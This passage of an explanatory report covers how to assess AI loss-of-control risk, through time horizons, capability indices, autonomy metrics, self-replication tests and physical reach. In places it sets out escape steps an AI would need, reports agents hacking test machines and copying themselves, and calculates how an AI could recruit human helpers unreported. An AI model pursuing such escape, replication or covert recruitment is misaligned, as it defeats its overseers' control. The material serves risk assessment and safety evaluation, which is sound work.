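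*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in late November, examines how long METR says tasks take humans. METR counts only successful attempts, so if four people try a task and only the fastest finishes, the task looks shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raises the AI systems' horizons by 28 to 47%.

| Choice or possible error | Effect on 50% horizons | Source |
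|---|---|---|
| Which tasks happen to be in the set | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| A different but reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | METR |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others | METR |
| Random error in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the leading models; anything from 0 to 60% is possible | METR |
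| Including failed human attempts | 28 to 47% higher | ErnestScribbler |
| A systematic error in human times as large as the spread between people | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |

These effects partly cancel out, and METR found that most reasonable choices produce estimates within its published intervals. But those intervals are wide, so quoting a horizon to the nearest hour gives a false impression of precision.

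The trend is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the individual points are. ErnestScribbler tried many ways of handling the human times, and the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. This is because if every human time were too short by the same factor, every horizon would shift by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same. At 3.6 months per doubling, a 2.3-fold error amounts to about four months of progress.

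That reassurance covers errors in the human times but not the choice of tasks or years, which changed the doubling time much more. ErnestScribbler also points out a bias that the public data can't rule out. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the error would grow with task length and change the trend.

Extending the trend into the future is riskier still. Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). All four matched the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely.

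### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so an increase from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether the two increases are equally hard for AI systems.

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount with each doubling of the time a task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data, requiring only that longer tasks not be easier on average. Their model predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did on all 12 of the scores they used.

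Difficulty barely increased with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, and was close to METR's straight line elsewhere. A system that could do typical 3-minute tasks was already close to doing typical 30-minute ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 to 300.

This affects estimates for older systems more than those for current ones. Estimates changed most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as models of the GPT-4 era, and the different methods nearly agreed for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also scored each system's ability directly, without converting it into time, and the rescaled scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly.

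Their result matters more for longer tasks, because nobody has shown how difficulty changes between a 30-hour task and a 300-hour one. Difficulty might level off again over that range, in which case horizons would shoot up with little real change in ability. It might also rise steeply, and then a real advance would barely lengthen them. An assessor therefore can't assume that a horizon of 80 hours is a fixed distance closer to loss of control than one of 40.

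Human time may also be a poor guide to difficulty in other kinds of work. When METR tried its method on video understanding, the time people needed was only weakly related to whether AI systems succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may need a different measure too.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, avoids relying on a single set of tasks by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale for comparing models over time. Like Nguyen and Fithian's analysis, it draws on item-response theory, a family of statistical methods that simultaneously estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions.

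In simplified form, a model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. This lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 88%. In log-odds these scores are about 1 and 2, so B is one unit ahead of A. On a harder benchmark, B scores 27% and model C scores 50%, which are about −1 and 0 in log-odds, so C is one unit ahead of B. C is therefore two units ahead of A, if both benchmarks respond equally to ability. The full calculation also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

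Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, of 11 November 2026. The previous record was 169, by GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Hong (2026) reported for Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2. The highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a September 2026 Epoch AI note. At that pace, the five-point gain over the previous record is about four months of progress.

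Merging benchmarks into one index lets Epoch AI add a harder benchmark when the best models saturate an existing one, while keeping the same scale. It reduces the influence of a fault in any single test. Researchers can also use the index to check whether a rise in time horizons is specific to METR's tasks.

The disadvantage is that the scores have no meaning outside their own scale. A 16-hour time horizon at least refers to tasks that someone can look at. A score of 174 makes sense only in comparison with other scores, and a model that scores 174 is not 3% more capable than one that scores 169.

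A single score also can't show which abilities a model is strong in. Two models with the same index value would pose very different risks of escape if one were excellent at mathematics and mediocre at breaking into computers, and the other the reverse. An assessor can use the index to judge how fast the field is moving and which models to test first, but needs the separate results for the abilities that the scenario requires.

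### From software tasks to loss of control

Both measures reflect ordinary work less closely than their names suggest. Hong tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR had earlier found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

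In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons inferred from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data on its internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. On the OpenAI comparison, a system with an inferred horizon of 33 hours would manage one-hour tasks at work. Part of the gap may come from converting index scores into horizons. The choice of curve can't explain a gap this large, because METR found that it changes the 80% horizon by a factor of about two.

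Escaping human control would also involve messy work, and it would require some abilities that software tasks don't test. The escape scenario used earlier to choose indicators shows what these tasks leave out.

| What an escaping system would have to do | How well the software tasks cover it |
|---|---|
| Copy its weights to an outside computer | Partly. The tasks include cybersecurity, but in self-contained settings where nobody fights back |
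| Rent or steal computers and pay for them | Poorly. This means dealing with outside companies, identity checks and payments |
| Keep itself running | Fairly well for repairs and debugging, poorly for reliability over many weeks |
| Avoid notice and survive attempts to remove it | Hardly at all. Defenders would change what they do in response |
| Decide when to act and what to risk | Hardly at all. The November judgement tasks come closest |

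Long-term strategy is the largest gap. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals the next problem, so the AI gets regular feedback on whether it is on the right track. An AI deciding whether to hide for a month or spread at once would get no such feedback, and might learn that it had chosen badly only when people shut it down. Designing a useful test of AI systems is somewhat similar, because nobody can run a program to check whether the design is good. METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful.

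Weak judgement is some protection, but relying on it would be unwise. A person who deliberately released a system could supply the strategy. Many copies could each try a different crude plan, and only one would need to work. METR's judgement tasks also concern AI research, so they are indirect evidence of how well a system would strategise in an escape.

A short time horizon is stronger evidence than a long one. A system that usually fails at one-hour software tasks almost certainly can't maintain itself on stolen computers for weeks, so a low result can rule out some scenarios. A high result removes that reassurance but doesn't show that the system could do this, because it may still lack other abilities it would need. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report based its reassuring judgement partly on agents failing at long tasks. Horizons are now about a working week, so that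 reason is much weaker, and a similar judgement would have to rest on evidence about reliability, strategy and the ability to avoid detection.

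## Measuring autonomy

Autonomy can mean an AI system's ability to act without people, or the freedom people give it to do so. A strong coding agent that has to ask before every command has high ability but little freedom. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe an agent with considerable freedom but limited ability. Its only tool is a calculator, and it runs in the background all day without anyone checking its calculations.

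An escape would require both ability and freedom, which change for different reasons. Ability usually rises when a developer releases a better model, while freedom can rise as soon as a user turns off a setting that asks for approval. An assessor who records a single figure for autonomy can't tell which has changed. The remedies differ too, because an operator can withdraw freedom the same day but can't easily make a model less able.

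A time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long they take a person. It doesn't directly measure how long the agent can act alone or how long users let it, and METR's tests leave out the people who would approve or interrupt the agent's work in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 with usage of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. METR had estimated that the model could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In practice, the median Claude Code turn, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. These figures don't show that users allow the model only a seventh of what it can manage, because the five hours are human working time and the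 42 minutes are machine time.

Many autonomy tests measure only capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Huang and colleagues likewise treat autonomy as a harm-enabling capability, so their loss-of-control score doesn't change when an operator gives a model more freedom.

### Testing ability through self-replication

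Self-replication is the most relevant test of ability for loss of control. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as an agent setting up a complete, working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the weights, the application code and the software that runs them.

Letting a model try to replicate itself on the open internet would be reckless, so testers usually split the process into steps and score each one in a controlled setting. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in RepliBench, which it published in April 2025. Its tasks cover obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and keeping the copy there.

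Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks, but the scoring counted at least one success in ten attempts as a pass. If the attempts were independent, a model would need a success rate of 6.7% per attempt to pass half the time (1 − 0.933¹⁰ = 0.5). A reader who took "above 50%" for a single-attempt rate could therefore overestimate the model's success rate several times over.

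AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto the computers and keep access to them. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified, and that a model making a real attempt would have to complete several in sequence without anyone noticing.

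### From the parts to the whole chain

An AI system can do well on each step of a task and still often fail the whole task. If it has a 90% chance of completing each of five independent steps, it has a 59% chance of completing all five (0.9⁵), or 95% if it can retry each failed step once.

Unless the steps are assumed to be independent, the five scores are consistent with the whole chain succeeding anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time. The rate is 90% if the same runs fail at every step, and 50% if no run would fail at more than one. The chance to retry also depends on the step, because a program that crashes can be run again, while a rejected identity check may alert somebody. Finding the actual success rate therefore requires testing the chain as a whole.

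In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research instructed agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable test computer and install a working copy of a model on it.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
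| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |

The rate rose sharply within nine months. With only 36 runs, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide, from about 65% to 90%, but even the low end is far above its predecessor's 16%. Stronger models have come out since, so these rates probably understate what the leading models of December 2026 could do on the same test.

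The Claude and GPT models didn't copy themselves, however, because their developers keep the weights private. The agents instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Some Qwen models did copy themselves, and the small Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, it took a single prompt and 2 hours 41 minutes to spread to three further machines in succession, each in a different country. The researchers then stopped it.

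Results for another Qwen model show how misleading a partial score can be. Qwen3.6-35B gained full control of the target computer in 81% of its runs but produced a working copy in only 13%. A test that stopped at the break-in would have given this model the same 81% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored for completing the whole chain.

All these rates exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those as failures would lower its rate from 33% to 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense when measuring ability, since a model that refuses may still be able to do the task. The lower figure is a better guide to how often the model would succeed if someone simply asked it to do the task.

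The Palisade test also omits much of what a real escape would involve. The targets were easy and undefended, and the agents didn't have to pay for computers or survive attempts to remove them. RepliBench covers payment and persistence, but only as separate tasks. An assessor needs both kinds of test, and should state which steps nobody has tested in sequence.

Companies may not supply these results unless asked. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards in its safety policy, reduced it to a checkpoint in 2024, and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model is released.

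Other tests of ability have become too easy. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy evaluations. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to judge whether the model could easily automate the work of entry-level researchers. That is a small sample. If one in ten researchers at the company thought the model could do this, a random group of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶).

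### Inspecting the freedom a system has

Stix and colleagues say that an assessor of a system's freedom should inspect three things. The *deployment context* is the system's job and the setting in which it does that job. *Affordances* are the resources and opportunities available to it for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or an email account. *Permissions*, a term they use in a narrower sense than usual, are what the operator authorises it to do with those affordances.

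Affordances and permissions limit each other. An AI system with access to a social media site may be able to read posts but lack permission to publish any. Another system may have permission to publish but no access to the site, and it could post as soon as someone connected it. An assessor who looks only at what a system can do today would miss this unused permission.

Some permissions also remove oversight as a side effect. A system that may run any code on a machine can act without its user's knowledge, even if the user never decided to stop supervising it. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that restricting systems to what their task requires makes them less useful, so commercial pressure will push operators to grant broader permissions.

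They consider a deployment high-stakes when a malfunction could do severe harm and when complexity or lack of time could let it cascade before anyone responds. These criteria are sensible, but they don't produce a number, which an assessor needs to compare this year with last year. Four quantities would cover most of what the assessor needs, and an operator could take them from its own logs, settings and drills.

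| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions a person approved | Approved actions divided by all actions | People may approve without reading |
| Length of unattended runs | Time and number of actions between one human input and the next; report the median and the longest | A faster model finishes sooner, so its runs look shorter although it has just as much freedom |
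| Number of write permissions | Systems the agent can change, rather than only read | Control of a web browser may matter more than fifty narrow permissions |
| Time to interrupt | In an unannounced drill, time from the alert to the agent's last action | A drill in office hours may flatter the result; helper agents may keep running |

Approval is the easiest of the four to fake, even unintentionally. Someone who approves 400 actions an hour has nine seconds to review each. An operator can check whether the review is real by occasionally inserting a harmless action that the person ought to reject, and counting how many of these the person approves.

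Time to interrupt is more informative when combined with the agent's speed. If an agent acts once every five seconds and people take ten minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will have taken 120 actions. If 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, which is Anthropic's estimate for agents using its models, that includes about one irreversible action. With the same time to interrupt, an agent that acts every second would take 600 actions, about five of them irreversible.

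### What the usage data show

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured how long Claude Code works in a single turn. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were giving existing models more freedom, though the product was also improving. The figure fell somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled. A change in who uses a product can shift this measure even if no individual user's behavior changes.

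People in their first 50 sessions with Claude Code let it run without any approval about 20% of the time, and those who had reached 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action to watching and stepping in.

That may be right, but interruptions are weak evidence that users would catch an agent working against them. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An agent that quietly did something harmful while appearing to make good progress would give users neither reason to interrupt.

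Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual tool uses by its customers' agents. About 80% came from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Claude made these classifications and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the involvement figures as upper limits. Involvement was lower for complex tasks, where mistakes are harder for a person to spot, than for the simplest ones (67% versus 87%).

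Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. Experts got about 12 actions from each prompt and novices about five, so a high count can reflect clear instructions as well as a lack of supervision.

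The June study leaves out non-interactive sessions, in which no person takes part. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of activity, and they are the sessions that someone assessing loss of control would most want to know about. The data also end in April, so the figures describe use in the spring and may not hold in December.

AI agents' affordances, meaning the actions their tools and access allow, have also grown. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents and estimated their use from downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% to 65% of estimated use. Most of the increase came from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a computer or browser. Stein couldn't see whether agents then called the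 tools, so the trend is firmer evidence of what developers install than of what agents do. AI is also helping to expand what agents can do. The share of new tool packages written with AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

In earlier work, AISI sorted more than 1,000 tool packages for finance into five "autonomy levels" and found that new ones increasingly belonged to the higher levels. Stein, who works at AISI, argues that an agent's autonomy depends on how people configure it, not on its tools. On that view, AISI's levels measure what the tools enable an agent to do rather than how autonomous it is. For example, an agent with a tool for transferring money may still have to wait for a person to confirm each transfer.

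### Scales of autonomy

Many organisations summarise autonomy as a level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known descendant is the self-driving car scale from SAE, an engineering association. The TrustX framework adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues designed for AI agents, each named after the user's role.

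| Level | User's role | How the agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action needs sign-off |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything; the user can read logs and press an emergency off-switch |

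These levels describe the user's role well, but the same level can cover both a harmless deployment and a dangerous one. The calculator agent is at level 5, and an agent that ran a power station's controls unsupervised would be too. Feng and colleagues point out that agents at different levels can also pose similar risks. A level 4 agent that can earn money as soon as its user clicks "approve" is about as risky as a level 5 agent that earns money alone.

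Level numbers also mean different things on different scales, as a comparison in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) shows. Level 4 on the driving scale means the car takes over when something fails. On a scale of human oversight, it means an AI system acts first and informs people afterwards. On a scale METR used in 2024, it means the ability to do tasks that take a day. METR's scale ranks ability and the oversight scale ranks freedom, so "level 4" means little unless the assessor names the scale.

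Assigning a level is difficult too. Feng and colleagues suggest running an agent on a set of tasks without help, then gradually adding human involvement until it reaches a chosen success rate. The amount of help it needs determines its level. But an agent could need help because it isn't good enough to work alone or because its designers made it wait for approval, so this procedure again mixes ability with freedom. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* instead proposes inspecting the agent's code for signs of its impact and of human oversight. This takes few resources and avoids running a risky agent. Feng and colleagues object that code can't show how people and the agent interact in practice. For example, an approval step looks the same in the code whether or not anyone reads the requests.

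Scoring autonomy and risk separately is more useful than assigning one label. Anthropic had Claude rate tool uses from 1 to 10 for autonomy and again for risk, then averaged the ratings for similar actions. Automated system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Because the ratings are a model's rough judgements, they are suitable for comparing actions but not for setting a limit.

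### One model in three deployments

Suppose a clinic uses a model to draft letters, a weather station uses the same model to summarise sensor logs, and a hosting company uses it to administer servers.

| | Letter drafter | Log summariser | Server administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 200 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Share a person approves | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Longest unattended run | 1 minute | 24 hours | 9 hours |
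| Systems it can change | 1 draft folder | 1 text file | 40, including the creation of new servers |
| Time to interrupt | 5 seconds | 12 hours | 20 minutes |
| Share of actions that are irreversible | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Level on Feng and colleagues' scale | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Unapproved irreversible actions per day | 0 | 0 | 39 |

The last row is the number of daily actions multiplied by the unapproved share and the irreversible share (5,000 × 0.98 × 0.008 ≈ 39). The model would get the same self-replication score in all three deployments, and its level on the scale is highest in the one where it can do the least harm. The server administrator is the most worrying deployment because it combines long unattended runs with the means to obtain more computers.

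An average over deployments would be the wrong value for the world as a whole. If 10,000 clinics and 50 hosting companies used the model this way, the average would be about 0.2 unapproved irreversible actions a day. Adding another 10,000 clinics would halve the average without making any server safer.

Because an escape needs only one opening, the assessment for active loss of control should use the value for the most permissive deployments of highly capable models and state how many there are. The number matters because small risks add up. If each server administrator had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of a serious incident, and incidents were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 5% with 50 administrators and 39% with 500. But as Stein notes, many agents run on the same few models, so one fault could affect all of them at once. Incidents would then be rarer than the calculation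 implies, but much larger.

Evaluators should also measure ability and freedom on the same system. If the most capable model runs only in a locked-down laboratory and the agents with the most freedom use a weaker one, combining the two highest values would describe a system that doesn't exist. That combination is still worth reporting as a possibility, because a change of settings could create it within a day.

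Passive loss of control calls for a different figure, the share of decisions across all deployments that no person checks.

The published data are more useful for measuring average autonomy than for finding extreme cases. To protect privacy, Anthropic leaves out groups of actions that only a few customers perform, which may include the most unusual deployments. It also can't reliably link its business customers' requests into sessions, so it doesn't know how long their agents run. To study the extreme cases, an assessor would have to ask the operators of the most capable models, including the AI developers, for logs of their least supervised agents and details of what those agents are permitted to do.

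## Measuring AI's reach into machines and infrastructure

Physical integration is how far AI systems can affect the physical world through robots, vehicles, weapons, factories and infrastructure. A list of software permissions doesn't show this, because the same kind of permission to send a command could let an AI agent dim an office light or stop a pumping station. An assessor can measure four parts of physical integration separately. One part is people who can act for an AI system, because a person with a van and a toolbox can do more for it than most robots can.

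| Part | Figure that is easy to find | Figure an assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and vehicles | Units sold or in use | How many a general-purpose AI can command, and how quickly people can override them |
| Industrial and infrastructure control | Share of companies that use AI | Share of control functions an AI can change without approval |
| Weapons and military decisions | Drones built, contracts signed | Share of attacks that a person has the time and information to reject |
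| People who carry out an AI's requests | Number of users | Share of requests that people carry out without checking |

### Robots and vehicles

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) reported in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) that factories had a record five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year, 59% of them in China. The IFR forecasts 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At 9% annual growth, the number of robots in operation doubles about every eight years, whereas the time horizons of leading AI models double within months.

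Figures for other robots need more care. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of another IFR release, gives 2025 sales of almost 250,000 professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, and about 7,000 full-size humanoids. These numbers come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and IFR doesn't scale them up to the whole industry. It also strongly discourages comparing reports from different years because the sample changes, so an assessor can't build a trend in humanoid sales from successive annual reports.

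Adding all robots together would be even more misleading. Suppliers also sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mainly for use in the home. These robots make up about 98% of the year's combined total of consumer, professional and industrial robots, so strong sales of robot vacuum cleaners would look like a large increase in physical integration.

An assessor needs to know how many robots a general-purpose AI can command and how quickly people can override it, not just how many robots there are. Many factory robots repeat a fixed program inside a safety cage and have no connection to a language model. Suppose a warehouse company owns 1,000 robots, its AI agent can command 200 of them, and staff can override the agent within 10 minutes. If the agent misbehaved, it would have up to 2,000 robot-minutes before people stopped it. A smaller company lets its agent run five robots overnight,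 when nobody can step in for 12 hours. That agent would have up to 3,600 robot-minutes, so the smaller company is more exposed.

Robot-minutes are a crude measure because a minute of a floor cleaner counts the same as a minute of a forklift. It's better to report each type of machine separately, including each type of vehicle that accepts remote driving commands. It also helps to record the largest number of machines that one account or software update can reach. An intruder might need only one password to command ten thousand robots that share a fleet-management system, but would have to break into every controller if the robots were managed separately.

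How well AI can direct a robot is a question of capability. In a March 2026 update to its AI Safety Clock, IMD (2026) reported that Google's Gemini Robotics lets robots carry out delicate tasks, including origami, and that the robot maker Figure had begun running its fleet around the clock. A month earlier, Bengio and colleagues had listed reasoning about physical space among the seemingly simple tasks that leading AI systems still struggled with. These findings are compatible, because a demonstration shows that a system can do something but not how often it succeeds. Both are now old enough that an assessor should look for newer results.

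A good test would use unrehearsed tasks in an unfamiliar building and record every time a person helped. IFR notes that most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a human to operate the robot remotely. Suppose a humanoid completes 90 of 100 tasks, but a remote operator steps in on 40 of the 100. Then 30 to 40 of its successes involved help, depending on how many of the assisted tasks failed, so it completed only 50 to 60% of the tasks unaided.

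### Industrial and infrastructure control

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, from power-station turbines to traffic signals. The most useful public account of where AI sits within OT is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. It uses the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing industrial networks into levels by distance from the machinery.

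| Level | What it contains | Typical or possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and the devices that move or switch equipment | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2 and 3 | Supervisory systems for one process or a whole site | Predictive models that warn of faults and recommend actions |
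| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and AI agents, possibly working on data exported from the plant |

A simple indicator based on these levels is the lowest one at which a general-purpose AI can change something as well as read it. Giving a language model the ability to change settings at level 2 would matter more than adding a hundred new chatbots at level 4. The nine agencies judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, partly because the models can invent false information.

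The guidance describes what is typical but doesn't measure how common it is. Assessors need surveys for that, and surveys are easy to misread. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (July 2026) reported that 5.0% of respondents had AI agents in production and another 16.2% were running a pilot. The question was about agents that help with the cybersecurity of industrial systems, so the 5.0% is not the share of plants that AI agents run.

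In the same survey, only 11.9% of respondents had formally reviewed where AI decisions could disrupt operations, safety systems or the physical process. The other 88% had no reviewed figure for their exposure to give an assessor. Nozomi Networks and its co-sponsor BlastWave sell security products, so they have an interest in finding such gaps, but the result still suggests that an assessor should enter "unknown" rather than zero for most plants.

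Electricity grids are better documented. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, describes machine learning in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) as a way to give its staff real-time information and recommendations, while staff make the decisions. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues report in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), written for the Idaho National Laboratory, that grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines, isolate faults and predict supply and demand.

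AI can also enter a grid without anyone at the utility deciding to hand over control. Stewart and colleagues write that a utility may build its own system, buy a tool that contains AI, or install devices such as smart meters that run AI themselves. CISA adds that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. An assessor who asks only about AI projects would miss this built-in AI, so the utility needs an inventory of every component that contains AI or relies on it. Stewart and colleagues also found that small utilities often lack the bargaining power to make suppliers change a product, and that US regulators watch them less closely than large ones. A national figure based on large utilities could therefore be too reassuring.

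All of this concerns access that operators have granted. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that the consultancy Booz Allen showed, in an isolated laboratory, that AI agents can also gain physical reach by working their way through a network. The assessor should therefore report granted access and reachable access separately. Reachable access can be measured partly by counting the connections that lead into the control network. CISA recommends that plants push data out to AI systems without giving them lasting inbound access.

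### Weapons and military decisions

Military data are the weakest of the four, because armed forces keep most of them secret. Outsiders mostly see production figures, contracts and public statements. IMD's March 2026 update collects several of these:

- Ukraine's drone production rose from 2.2 million in 2024 to 4.5 million in 2025, and AI navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%.
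- The Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. It announced in January 2026 that it would become an "AI-first warfighting force".
- xAI agreed to put its Grok model on classified military networks without restrictions on use, while Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance.

IMD's account is second-hand, so a formal assessment should trace each figure to its original source. The figures also measure different things. The production total covers drones in general, and software that steers a drone to a target is very different from a general-purpose AI that decides whom to attack. A contract's value shows how much a military may spend on AI, but not what authority the AI will have.

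Override time also works differently for weapons. Nobody can recall a drone that steers itself after jamming has cut its radio link, but the loss of control can last only as long as its battery keeps it flying, such as 30 minutes. An AI system that recommends targets has no such limit, so the assessor needs to know how long a person has to consider each recommendation, what information they see, and how often they reject one.

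IMD also describes a February 2026 study in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London put leading AI models in charge of simulated nuclear crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. This is evidence about how models choose when given such a role, so it belongs under propensity rather than physical integration. A simulation can't show how close AI systems are to real nuclear weapons.

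An outside assessor will often have no figure for military decisions. The European Union's AI Act won't provide one, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An honest assessor would record a range and note which conclusions change between its two ends.

### People who carry out an AI's requests

In 2023, GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, getting help with a task it couldn't do itself without needing a robot. Workplaces are now building systems through which people could routinely give AI such help. Stewart and colleagues describe VoltWrite, a generative AI system from the American electricity cooperative Dairyland Power, which field inspectors use through augmented-reality glasses. Such a display can show instructions as easily as information to an inspector who is standing next to the equipment and could act on them.

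The share of unusual requests that people carry out without checking with anyone is a better measure of this kind of reach than the number of users. An organisation could estimate it by having its AI system make harmless but improper requests, such as asking a technician to plug in an unlabelled device, much as companies test their staff with fake phishing emails. If 30 of 200 staff comply, the rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 21%.

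The share of people who report the request also matters. Suppose 15% of people comply, 10% report the request and the rest ignore it, independently of one another. An AI system that wrote to 20 people at once would find at least one helper 96% of the time (1 − 0.85²⁰), but would do so without anyone reporting it only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ − 0.75²⁰). If it wrote to one person at a time and stopped at the first who complied, its chance of finding a helper before anyone reported it would rise to about 60%, because 15 of every 25 people who either comply or report are helpers. Doubling the reporting rate to 20% would cut that chance to about 43%. Training staff to report odd requests is therefore worthwhile even if just as many still comply.

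Such a test covers only people who already work with the system. Strangers whom an AI pays may behave differently, and they may not know they are working for an AI. To assess an AI's ability to act through strangers, the assessor can check how much money an agent may spend without approval and whether it has an account on a site for hiring people.

### A worked example for a power grid

For infrastructure, three measurements together are more useful than any count of devices: the share of control functions an AI can change without approval, the time people need to restore manual control, and the number of trained staff left to operate the systems by hand.

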